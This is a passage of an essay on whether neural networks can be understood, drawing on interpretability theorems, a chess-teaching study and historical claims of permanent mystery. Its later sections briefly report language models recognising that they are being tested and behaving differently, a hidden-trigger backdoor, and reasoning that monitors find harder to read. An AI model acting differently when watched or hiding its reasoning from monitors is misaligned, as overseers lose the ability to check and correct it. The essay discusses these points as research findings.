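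This comparison removes findings that have nothing to do with training, but it doesn't show which of several explanations of a trained network is correct. Finding the correct one often takes better interventions. Suppose a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs yes if either is on. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a circuit containing only the other looks complete. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But turning A on while the input is off makes the network output yes, which a circuit containing only B cannot explain. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit that contains both.

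Here it was easy to see which intervention to try. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will reveal them. Meloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot narrow the candidate explanations to one report all that fit.

### When the evidence is enough

Some recent theorems give conditions under which a network's activations have a single correct reading. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) considers networks that learn to classify things whose labels depend on a few hidden variables, and asks whether the best possible network recovers those variables. If a layer has enough dimensions, the part of its activations that affects the answer consists of weighted sums of the variables, but if it has too few, the network generally has to distort the variables.

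Weighted sums still do not show what each neuron stands for. Zhou and Klindt found two results that go further, each under a different assumption about how the data arise. First, every neuron encodes exactly one variable if there are as many neurons as variables, activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. Second, when only a few variables are active at a time, a method that looks for sparse combinations can recover them if different combinations of active variables always produce different activations. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions meets this condition when one feature is active at a time but not when two are, because features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2.

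The theorems assume perfect training and a particular relation between variables and labels, so they do not guarantee that anyone can interpret a given language model. They also address only what a layer represents, not how the network uses it.

To address that gap, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should separate four questions that are easy to confuse: whether information is present, whether the network uses it, what a component does with it, and how the components work together. Their examples from neuroscience show how an intervention can mislead. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain impairs its singing at once, but finches with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions downstream, which makes the silenced region look more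 important than it is. In language models, switching off an attention head can make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say beforehand which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. They also suggest looking for what stays the same across networks. In some studies, the components of a circuit changed as a model trained or grew, while the procedure they carried out stayed much the same. An explanation can therefore be unique at the level of the procedure even if it isn't for individual neurons.

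### Does it matter if several explanations remain?

In other sciences, a phenomenon can have more than one explanation without being considered mysterious. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Joseph-Louis Lagrange's version of mechanics or William Rowan Hamilton's. The two start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

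If two explanations of a network lead to different predictions for some input or intervention, researchers can in principle test which is right. When the predictions match for every input and intervention, choosing between the explanations makes no difference to what anyone can predict or control. People who believe that a network has one true procedure may still want to know which it is, but it is hard to say what they would be missing without that knowledge.

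Explanations are hardest to choose between when they disagree only about inputs that nobody has thought to try. An account might fit a model's behaviour on ordinary text perfectly and still miss a hidden trigger such as the year 2032. That is a good reason not to rely on an explanation merely because it fits. But the lack of a unique explanation is a weak argument that networks can never be understood, because better experiments reduced the number of good explanations for the small networks that had too many.

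### Explanations that people could not follow

The claim from human limits could still be true even if there were only one explanation. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". It also presents Yampolskiy's proposal to measure an algorithm's complexity by the least intelligence someone would need to design or understand it. If an algorithm needs more intelligence than any human has, no human can understand it, much as McGinn thinks no human can understand how brains produce consciousness.

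Yampolskiy's argument depends largely on requiring explanations to be completely accurate. Newton's explanation of the tides would fail this standard because it leaves out the shape of every harbour. If an explanation may leave out details that don't matter for its purpose, a decision that is unexplainable in Yampolskiy's sense could still have a good explanation.

The argument about intelligence has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't tell us whether a particular chatbot is too complicated for anyone to understand. Some algorithms plausibly are, since a mind with a limited number of possible states cannot have a separate thought for each of a much larger number of machines. But there is no agreed way to measure the least intelligence needed to understand an algorithm. People also understand many things together that none of them understands alone, by writing results down and dividing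 up the work. Yampolskiy calls his claims impossibility results, but they are not proved limits like Turing's, whose assumptions anyone can check against a given case.

Krenn has a more specific worry, which is that physicists will be given solutions nobody understands. According to Newsroom America, he expects this to happen, probably in the near future, and calls it the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. A physicist could use such a solution to predict an experiment and still have no idea why it works. But Krenn doesn't claim that physicists will never understand these solutions.

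### What four grandmasters learned

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine found by itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

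The researchers treated each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that seemed absent from human games and that helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves after it had seen some examples. For each remaining concept, they picked chess positions in which it mattered.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of the game. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then saw AlphaZero's move and its calculations for the same positions. Finally they tried new positions that involved the same concepts. Across the three stages each player worked through 36 or 48 puzzles. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

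| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so in one variation White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations, and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

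Not every lesson worked. One taught the concept of gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position illustrating this concept before the lesson, but rejected it in another afterwards.

The gains are encouraging, but each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and as many after it, so the improvements come to five, three, two and one more correct answers. Every player saw AlphaZero's moves, so we can't tell how much they would have improved from practice alone. The later puzzles may also have been easier.

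Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is not beyond human grasp. That may well be true of the concepts they taught, but they chose those concepts partly because another program could be taught them. The study is decent evidence against the view that whatever a machine discovers by itself must be foreign to us, but it can't show how much of AlphaZero's play rests on ideas that no person could learn.

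Choosing the right move is also different from being able to explain it. The players' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas, but Newsroom America reports that it is hard to judge how completely. It adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists would want to explain their methods to one another. A physicist who could recognise correct solutions but not justify them would have only part of what Krenn wants.

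### Are the features real?

Some critics think interpretability researchers are explaining things that do not exist. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse the field of *reification*, or treating an abstraction as if it were real. They wrote after Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI that researchers had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

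Their comparison is with intelligence testing. In the early twentieth century the psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They used factor analysis, a method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few underlying numbers, and took the main one to be intelligence itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method would produce such a number from anything. This is easy to see with two measurements whose correlation is r. If we put both on the same scale, a single combined number accounts for this share of their variation:

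(1 + |r|)/2

The share is never less than half. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is 60 per cent, even if the measurements are of things as different as oak trees and the speeds of boats. Finding such a share is therefore not evidence that one thing causes both measurements.

Weatherby and colleagues see the same mistake in interpretability, and point out that laboratories disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them. Disagreement of this kind is common in young fields, so it doesn't count for much. The danger of mistaking a product of the method for a part of the network is real, however, as the random networks show. Several tests bear on whether a given feature is such an artifact:

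| Test | Result that would support the charge | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same method on a random network | Equally convincing features | Much weaker features |
| Repeat it with new texts or a new random start | Different features | The same features |
| Change the feature's activation | No more effect than changing a random direction | The effect that the label predicts |
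| Use the label to predict behaviour on new inputs | No better than guessing from the input | Clearly better |

The evidence so far is mixed, and the charge may be true of only some reported features. Sparse autoencoders can do badly on the first test, and some transcoder features do badly on the second. But Claude's features for Texas passed the third, and the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested held up on newly written text.

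Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, shows one way to measure more carefully. To find neurons that respond to a "for" loop in code, Wilam compares prompts that contain such a loop with prompts that use the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of prompt, divided by how much its activation normally varies. A score of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is higher for the loop by twice its normal variation. Wilam then repeats the measurement with a second set of prompts to see how much the scores change by chance, shuffles the labels to check that the difference disappears, and uses a copy of the network with random weights as a baseline.

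Gould's objection still applies when measurements are repeatable, because scores on intelligence tests are repeatable too. But researchers who study networks can change a single feature and observe the result, whereas Spearman could not raise a person's general intelligence and leave everything else alone. If the network then behaves as the researchers predicted, and changing random directions has no such effect, the feature is at least a real part of how the network works.

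A feature might still have the wrong name. "Texas" is a fairly safe label because it predicts particular answers to particular questions. To justify calling a feature "fear", researchers would have to find something that label predicts and a plainer one, such as "text about danger", does not.

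## What the cases share and where neural networks differ

The table compares the older claims with the three arguments about neural networks. The years run from each claim to the result that overturned it, or to 2026 if nothing has.

| Claim | Ground | What was missing | What supplied it | Years | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn what stars are made of (Comte, 1835) | Access | A concept: each element has its own spectral lines | Kirchhoff's comparison of flames with sunlight | 26 | How much of each element a star contains |
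| Only living cells can ferment sugar (about 1860) | Irreducibility | An instrument: a gentle way to break open yeast | Buchner's sand and press | About 40 | Which enzymes do the work |
| No machine could build an embryo (Driesch, 1899) | Irreducibility | A concept: one rule that every cell follows | Wolpert's positional information | 70 | How real gradients adjust to an embryo's size |
| No mechanism could carry heredity (Haldane, 1913) | Irreducibility | A concept: information in the order of similar units | The structure of DNA | 40 | How a genome produces a body |
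| Chemistry does not follow from the laws of the elements (Mill, 1843; Broad, 1925) | Irreducibility | A law, and a calculation that used it | Quantum mechanics, applied by Heitler and London | 84 or 2 | Exact solutions for large molecules |
| Proteins cannot find their shape by blind search (Levinthal, 1969) | None, since he did not say "never" | A calculation: predicting the shape | AlphaFold 2 | 51 | How the chain folds |
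| Nobody will know how matter produces feeling (du Bois-Reymond, 1872) | Human limits | Unknown | Nothing yet | 154 so far | The whole question |
| No program can tell whether every program stops (Turing, 1936) | Proof | Nothing | Nothing | Stands | Whether many particular programs stop |
| Networks: superposition hides the features (2022) | Access to the features | A tool: a way to find the features | Partly, sparse autoencoders and studies of single neurons | 4 so far | How thousands of features combine |
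| Networks: there is too much to explain (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) | Computation | A calculation: a faster search for what matters | Partly, AI agents | 1 so far | Rare and hidden behaviours |
| Networks: no explanation that people could follow (Yampolskiy, 2019) | Human limits | Experiments that choose between explanations, and ways to teach the result | Partly, interventions on small networks and lessons for chess players | 7 so far | Whether this works for large models |

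The time between a claim of mystery and its answer depends heavily on where one starts counting. The same discovery answered Mill's and Broad's doubts about chemistry, 84 years after Mill stated his and two years after Broad stated his.

In several cases people lacked a concept, which is harder to notice than lacking an instrument. Researchers who wanted to ferment sugar without living yeast knew they needed a way to break open the cells without spoiling the contents, and one of them eventually found it. Driesch, however, could not have known he needed the concept of positional information, because nobody had thought of it yet. Someone in his position would have had difficulty telling whether a problem needed a new idea or had no solution.

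The claims were also proved wrong long before anyone had a full explanation. Kirchhoff refuted Comte by identifying a few metals in the Sun. The claim that nobody can understand neural networks could likewise be proved wrong while most of what happens inside them is still unexplained.

### "Such claims have always failed"

Some past claims of permanent mystery have held up so far. Turing's result stands, and nobody has explained consciousness, so we can't conclude that the claim about neural networks will fail on the grounds that all such claims have. It is hard to show even that such claims usually fail, because of how people collect the examples.

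Suppose that scientists and philosophers have made 200 in-principle claims, and that somebody compiles a list of only those that fell. If 20 per cent of the claims fell, the list has 40 entries. If 90 per cent fell, it has 180. The share of failures on the list is then

40/40 = 100 per cent

or

180/180 = 100 per cent

The list would show a rate of 100 per cent whatever the true rate, so it is no evidence about that rate. We could learn something from its length if we knew how many claims people had made in total, but nobody has counted them.

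A milder preference for failures also distorts the record. Suppose that a fallen claim is ten times as likely to get into the history books as one that still stands. If a fraction f of all claims fell, the share of failures in the books is

10f/(10f + 1 − f)

If f is 0.2, this is 2/2.8, or about 71 per cent. A reader of those books would think that most such claims fail, although four in five have stood.

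A list fixed in advance is different. Suppose somebody picks three claims at random before anyone knows how they will turn out, and all three fall. The chance of that is

0.2³ = 0.008 if 20 per cent of such claims fall

0.9³ = 0.729 if 90 per cent fall

The result is about 91 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so these three claims are better evidence than any number of failures collected afterwards.

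Du Bois-Reymond's riddles are the nearest thing to such a list, and nobody has solved, in the sense he meant, any of the three he called insoluble. By the same arithmetic, that result is 0.8³/0.1³ = 512 times as likely at the lower rate. This ratio greatly overstates the evidence, because he did not pick his riddles at random, they are not independent, and perhaps no discovery would count as an answer to the one about matter. Someone could also still solve one of the three.

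Lists of failures have other uses. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on forecasting, recommends reading them to correct overconfidence that something cannot be done. It also recommends recording one's own negative predictions, which would in time produce a fairer list. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for pessimistic claims that were wrong, although even a smarter scientist of the time could not have known it. Only failures can answer that question, so selecting them does no harm. He suggested not counting a prediction of technological impossibility as an error if the technology took more than about seventy years to arrive. Applied to explanations, this rule would excuse Mill and make Driesch a borderline case.

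*Why is this style of pessimism repeatedly wrong?* is about predictions that resources will run out. A commenter objected that the examples might be cherry-picked, since pessimists about perpetual motion and faster-than-light travel have been right so far. The reply was that the claim covered only resources, and that a public request for counterexamples had produced no major ones from the last couple of centuries. Asking for counterexamples within a narrow class is a much better test than listing failed predictions.

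### Claims of different kinds

It is hard to find a narrow class of cases that includes neural networks. Several of the famous pessimists did not claim that the mysteries were permanent. Darwin and Pasteur only admitted their ignorance, and Levinthal suggested a solution to the paradox named after him.

Even one sentence can leave it unclear whether the writer thinks something is unexplained so far or can never be explained. Lord Kelvin, who believed in a vital principle, called the influence of life on matter infinitely beyond "the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky quotes this in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007) as an example of reverence for mystery. One commenter pointed out that "hitherto" leaves room for later success, and another answered that "infinitely" does not. Kelvin went on to say that the growth of plants from a seed was infinitely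 different from anything atoms could produce by chance, which is much closer to saying that science could never explain it.

Some claims are also listed as failures by mistake. One reader who answered Yudkowsky's request for examples named Mortimer Taube, who had written in 1960 that machines could not play chess. Another reader looked up the context and argued that Taube meant that playing chess involves something like a human player's experience of the board. On this reading, Taube did not deny that machines could choose good moves, and no chess program has refuted his claim.

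The grounds for the claims matter more than how many there were. In the table, every claim based on irreducibility proved wrong, and so did Comte's, which was based on lack of access. Du Bois-Reymond's claim about consciousness still stands, as does Turing's proof. Claims based on computational difficulty have had mixed results, because chemists and biologists found ways around the difficulty for the molecules they cared about, while the general problems are still hard. People who doubt that neural networks can be understood argue mainly from computational difficulty and human limits. Hardly anyone thinks that a network is governed by laws beyond its own arithmetic, so the failure of vitalism is weak evidence against their arguments.

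### What makes networks easier to study

Researchers with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and activation, so they do not face Comte's difficulty. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah points out that neuroscientists can record only some nerve cells, with noise, and that even a complete map of the connections would not tell them how strong each connection is. Olah also notes that image networks reuse the same weights at every place in the image, so they have few distinct neurons. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million nerve cells, while the corresponding part of the network InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons. At a minute per cell or neuron, a person could examine that part of InceptionV1 in 17 hours, but the brain area would take about 1,400 working years.

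Bateson could see chromosomes but had no way to detect the order of their units. A network has no hidden property of that kind, since its weights and structure determine what it does with any input. But complete records do not guarantee understanding. Biologists have the roundworm's complete genome and still cannot work out from it how the worm develops. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could look for them. Researchers must likewise propose a feature before they can test for it, though such tests are far easier in a network than in a worm.

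This access also depends on who owns the model. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods would work on models whose design is secret.

Researchers can also alter any part of a network and run it again with everything else unchanged. Embryologists lacked this control, and Roux's frog experiment misled him because the result also depended on which way up the egg lay. Bohr worried that measuring every atom in an animal would kill it, but recording a network's activations does not disturb the calculation. Different laboratories can also study exact copies of one network, whereas no two brains have the same nerve cells. Delbrück's group got part of this advantage by agreeing to work on the same few phages.

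The third advantage is that researchers know how training works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that most sciences have to infer the equations that govern their subject, while the people who train a network write its equations themselves. They can record every step of learning and rerun training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with evolution.

Researchers know the rules a neural network follows, but this advantage is limited because knowing a system's rules doesn't always make its behavior predictable. Astronomers know the law of gravity but cannot predict where in its orbit the Earth will be in 100 million years. Chemists had the Schrödinger equation by 1926 but needed decades to find good approximations for large molecules. Researchers can inspect every part of a network, as Broad's archangel could inspect every atom, but they lack the archangel's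 mathematical ability.

### What makes networks harder to study

Nothing guarantees that a neural network consists of simple parts. Chemists turned out to need only about ninety natural elements, and geneticists a table of 64 codons, but nobody could have known this in advance. Biochemists have found no comparable table for protein folding. Training selects for good predictions, not for ease of explanation, much as evolution selects for survival.

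The tools for finding parts can also mislead. Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder has, whereas chemists could not choose how many elements there were. In its 2023 study of a layer with 512 neurons, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings the usual quality scores did not distinguish autoencoders for trained models from autoencoders for models with random weights.

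Evidence from single neurons is more encouraging. Tigges and colleagues, whose short descriptions predicted much of what neurons do, found that the descriptions worked best when a neuron's activation was in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range, which is also where neurons had most of their influence. Arora and colleagues used neurons to repeat a case study that other researchers had done with learned features, and got similar results. This agreement is valuable because two different methods are less likely to share a mistake, which is also why Hershey and Chase's experiment strengthened Avery's case for DNA.

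The second difficulty is that companies replace their models every few months. Sodium has the same spectral lines in a laboratory flame and in Aldebaran, so chemists had to find them only once. Suppose that it takes three years to understand a model, and that a new one appears every six months. If nothing carries over, researchers finish when the model is six generations old. If a fraction r of the work carries over, each new model takes

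3 × (1 − r) years

and researchers can keep up if this is at most half a year, which requires r to be at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure. There are signs that some findings carry over, since different networks often learn similar representations, and Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. But inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons for each token, so there may also be more to explain each time.

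Deployment also sets a deadline for understanding neural networks. Nobody needed to know the composition of Aldebaran by a particular date, and most of the overturned claims in the table lasted for decades. The tides are a closer comparison, because sailors needed to know the time of high water long before Newton, and used tables that worked without an explanation. Interpretability researchers have begun to make similar compromises. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Experience of regular tides in Europe misled Cook off Queensland, and a method that works without an explanation may similarly fail when a model is used in a new situation.

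The fourth difficulty has no good precedent among the older cases. A language model can tell from its prompt that it is being tested, and this can change how it behaves. A star's light does not change because someone observes it. Driesch's embryos did reorganise themselves when he separated their cells, but they were reacting to the damage, not to being studied. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more in some cases. In January 2026 Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri, its tool for automated behavioural tests, more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests.

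Access to the network helps here too, because a model may respond to clues in its prompt but gets none from the recording of its activations. Researchers can therefore compare what happens inside it during ordinary use with what happens during a test. Such recordings matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

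### Is the mystery in the thing or in the observer?

Yudkowsky offers a general argument against claims that something cannot be understood even in principle, and it does not depend on how many such claims have failed. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, he argues that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind and not about the thing they are ignorant of, so nothing is mysterious in itself. In his view, vitalists noticed a gap in their knowledge and invented a substance to fill it. In another essay, hosted on Read the Sequences, he extends this to questions that seem to have no possible answer, which he takes as a sign that something is wrong with how we are thinking.

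Yudkowsky lists some warning signs of a false explanation. It ends curiosity without predicting anything, it has no working parts, its supporters take pride in their ignorance, and the phenomenon stays as mysterious as before. Entelechy fits this description fairly well, since Driesch gave no law for it. Comte's claim does not, because he proposed no mysterious substance and was just wrong about what light can reveal. Yudkowsky also says both that the vital force could explain any observation and that the synthesis of urea was a major blow to it. A commenter noticed the tension, and a reply called this "a fair point" but added that every such theory rules out at least one thing, the discovery of an ordinary explanation.

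The argument works best against claims from irreducibility, which attribute something special to the thing itself. It is much weaker against claims from human limits, because McGinn and Yampolskiy already locate the difficulty in the observer. A dog cannot learn calculus, even though calculus is not mysterious in itself. Claims from computation survive the argument for a similar reason. The best fold for a chain of beads on a grid is a definite fact, but finding it may take longer than anyone can wait.

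Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more specific reason to expect that networks have explanations. A network that handles text it never saw in training must have learned regularities, and anything with regularities can be described in less space than a complete record would take. A shorter description isn't necessarily easier to understand, just as a compressed computer file is no easier to read than the original. They therefore present the claim that people can understand the procedures networks learn as a separate conjecture.

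Even if the conjecture is true, we can't infer from it when an explanation will be found. Anthropic's team changed its priorities, but not because it had decided that full understanding was impossible. Lindsey's reasons are that models already misbehave in ways that need investigating, and that reading their outputs may reveal less in future. Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to think that an explanation of these models exists, but no reason to think that anyone will find it while the models are still in use.
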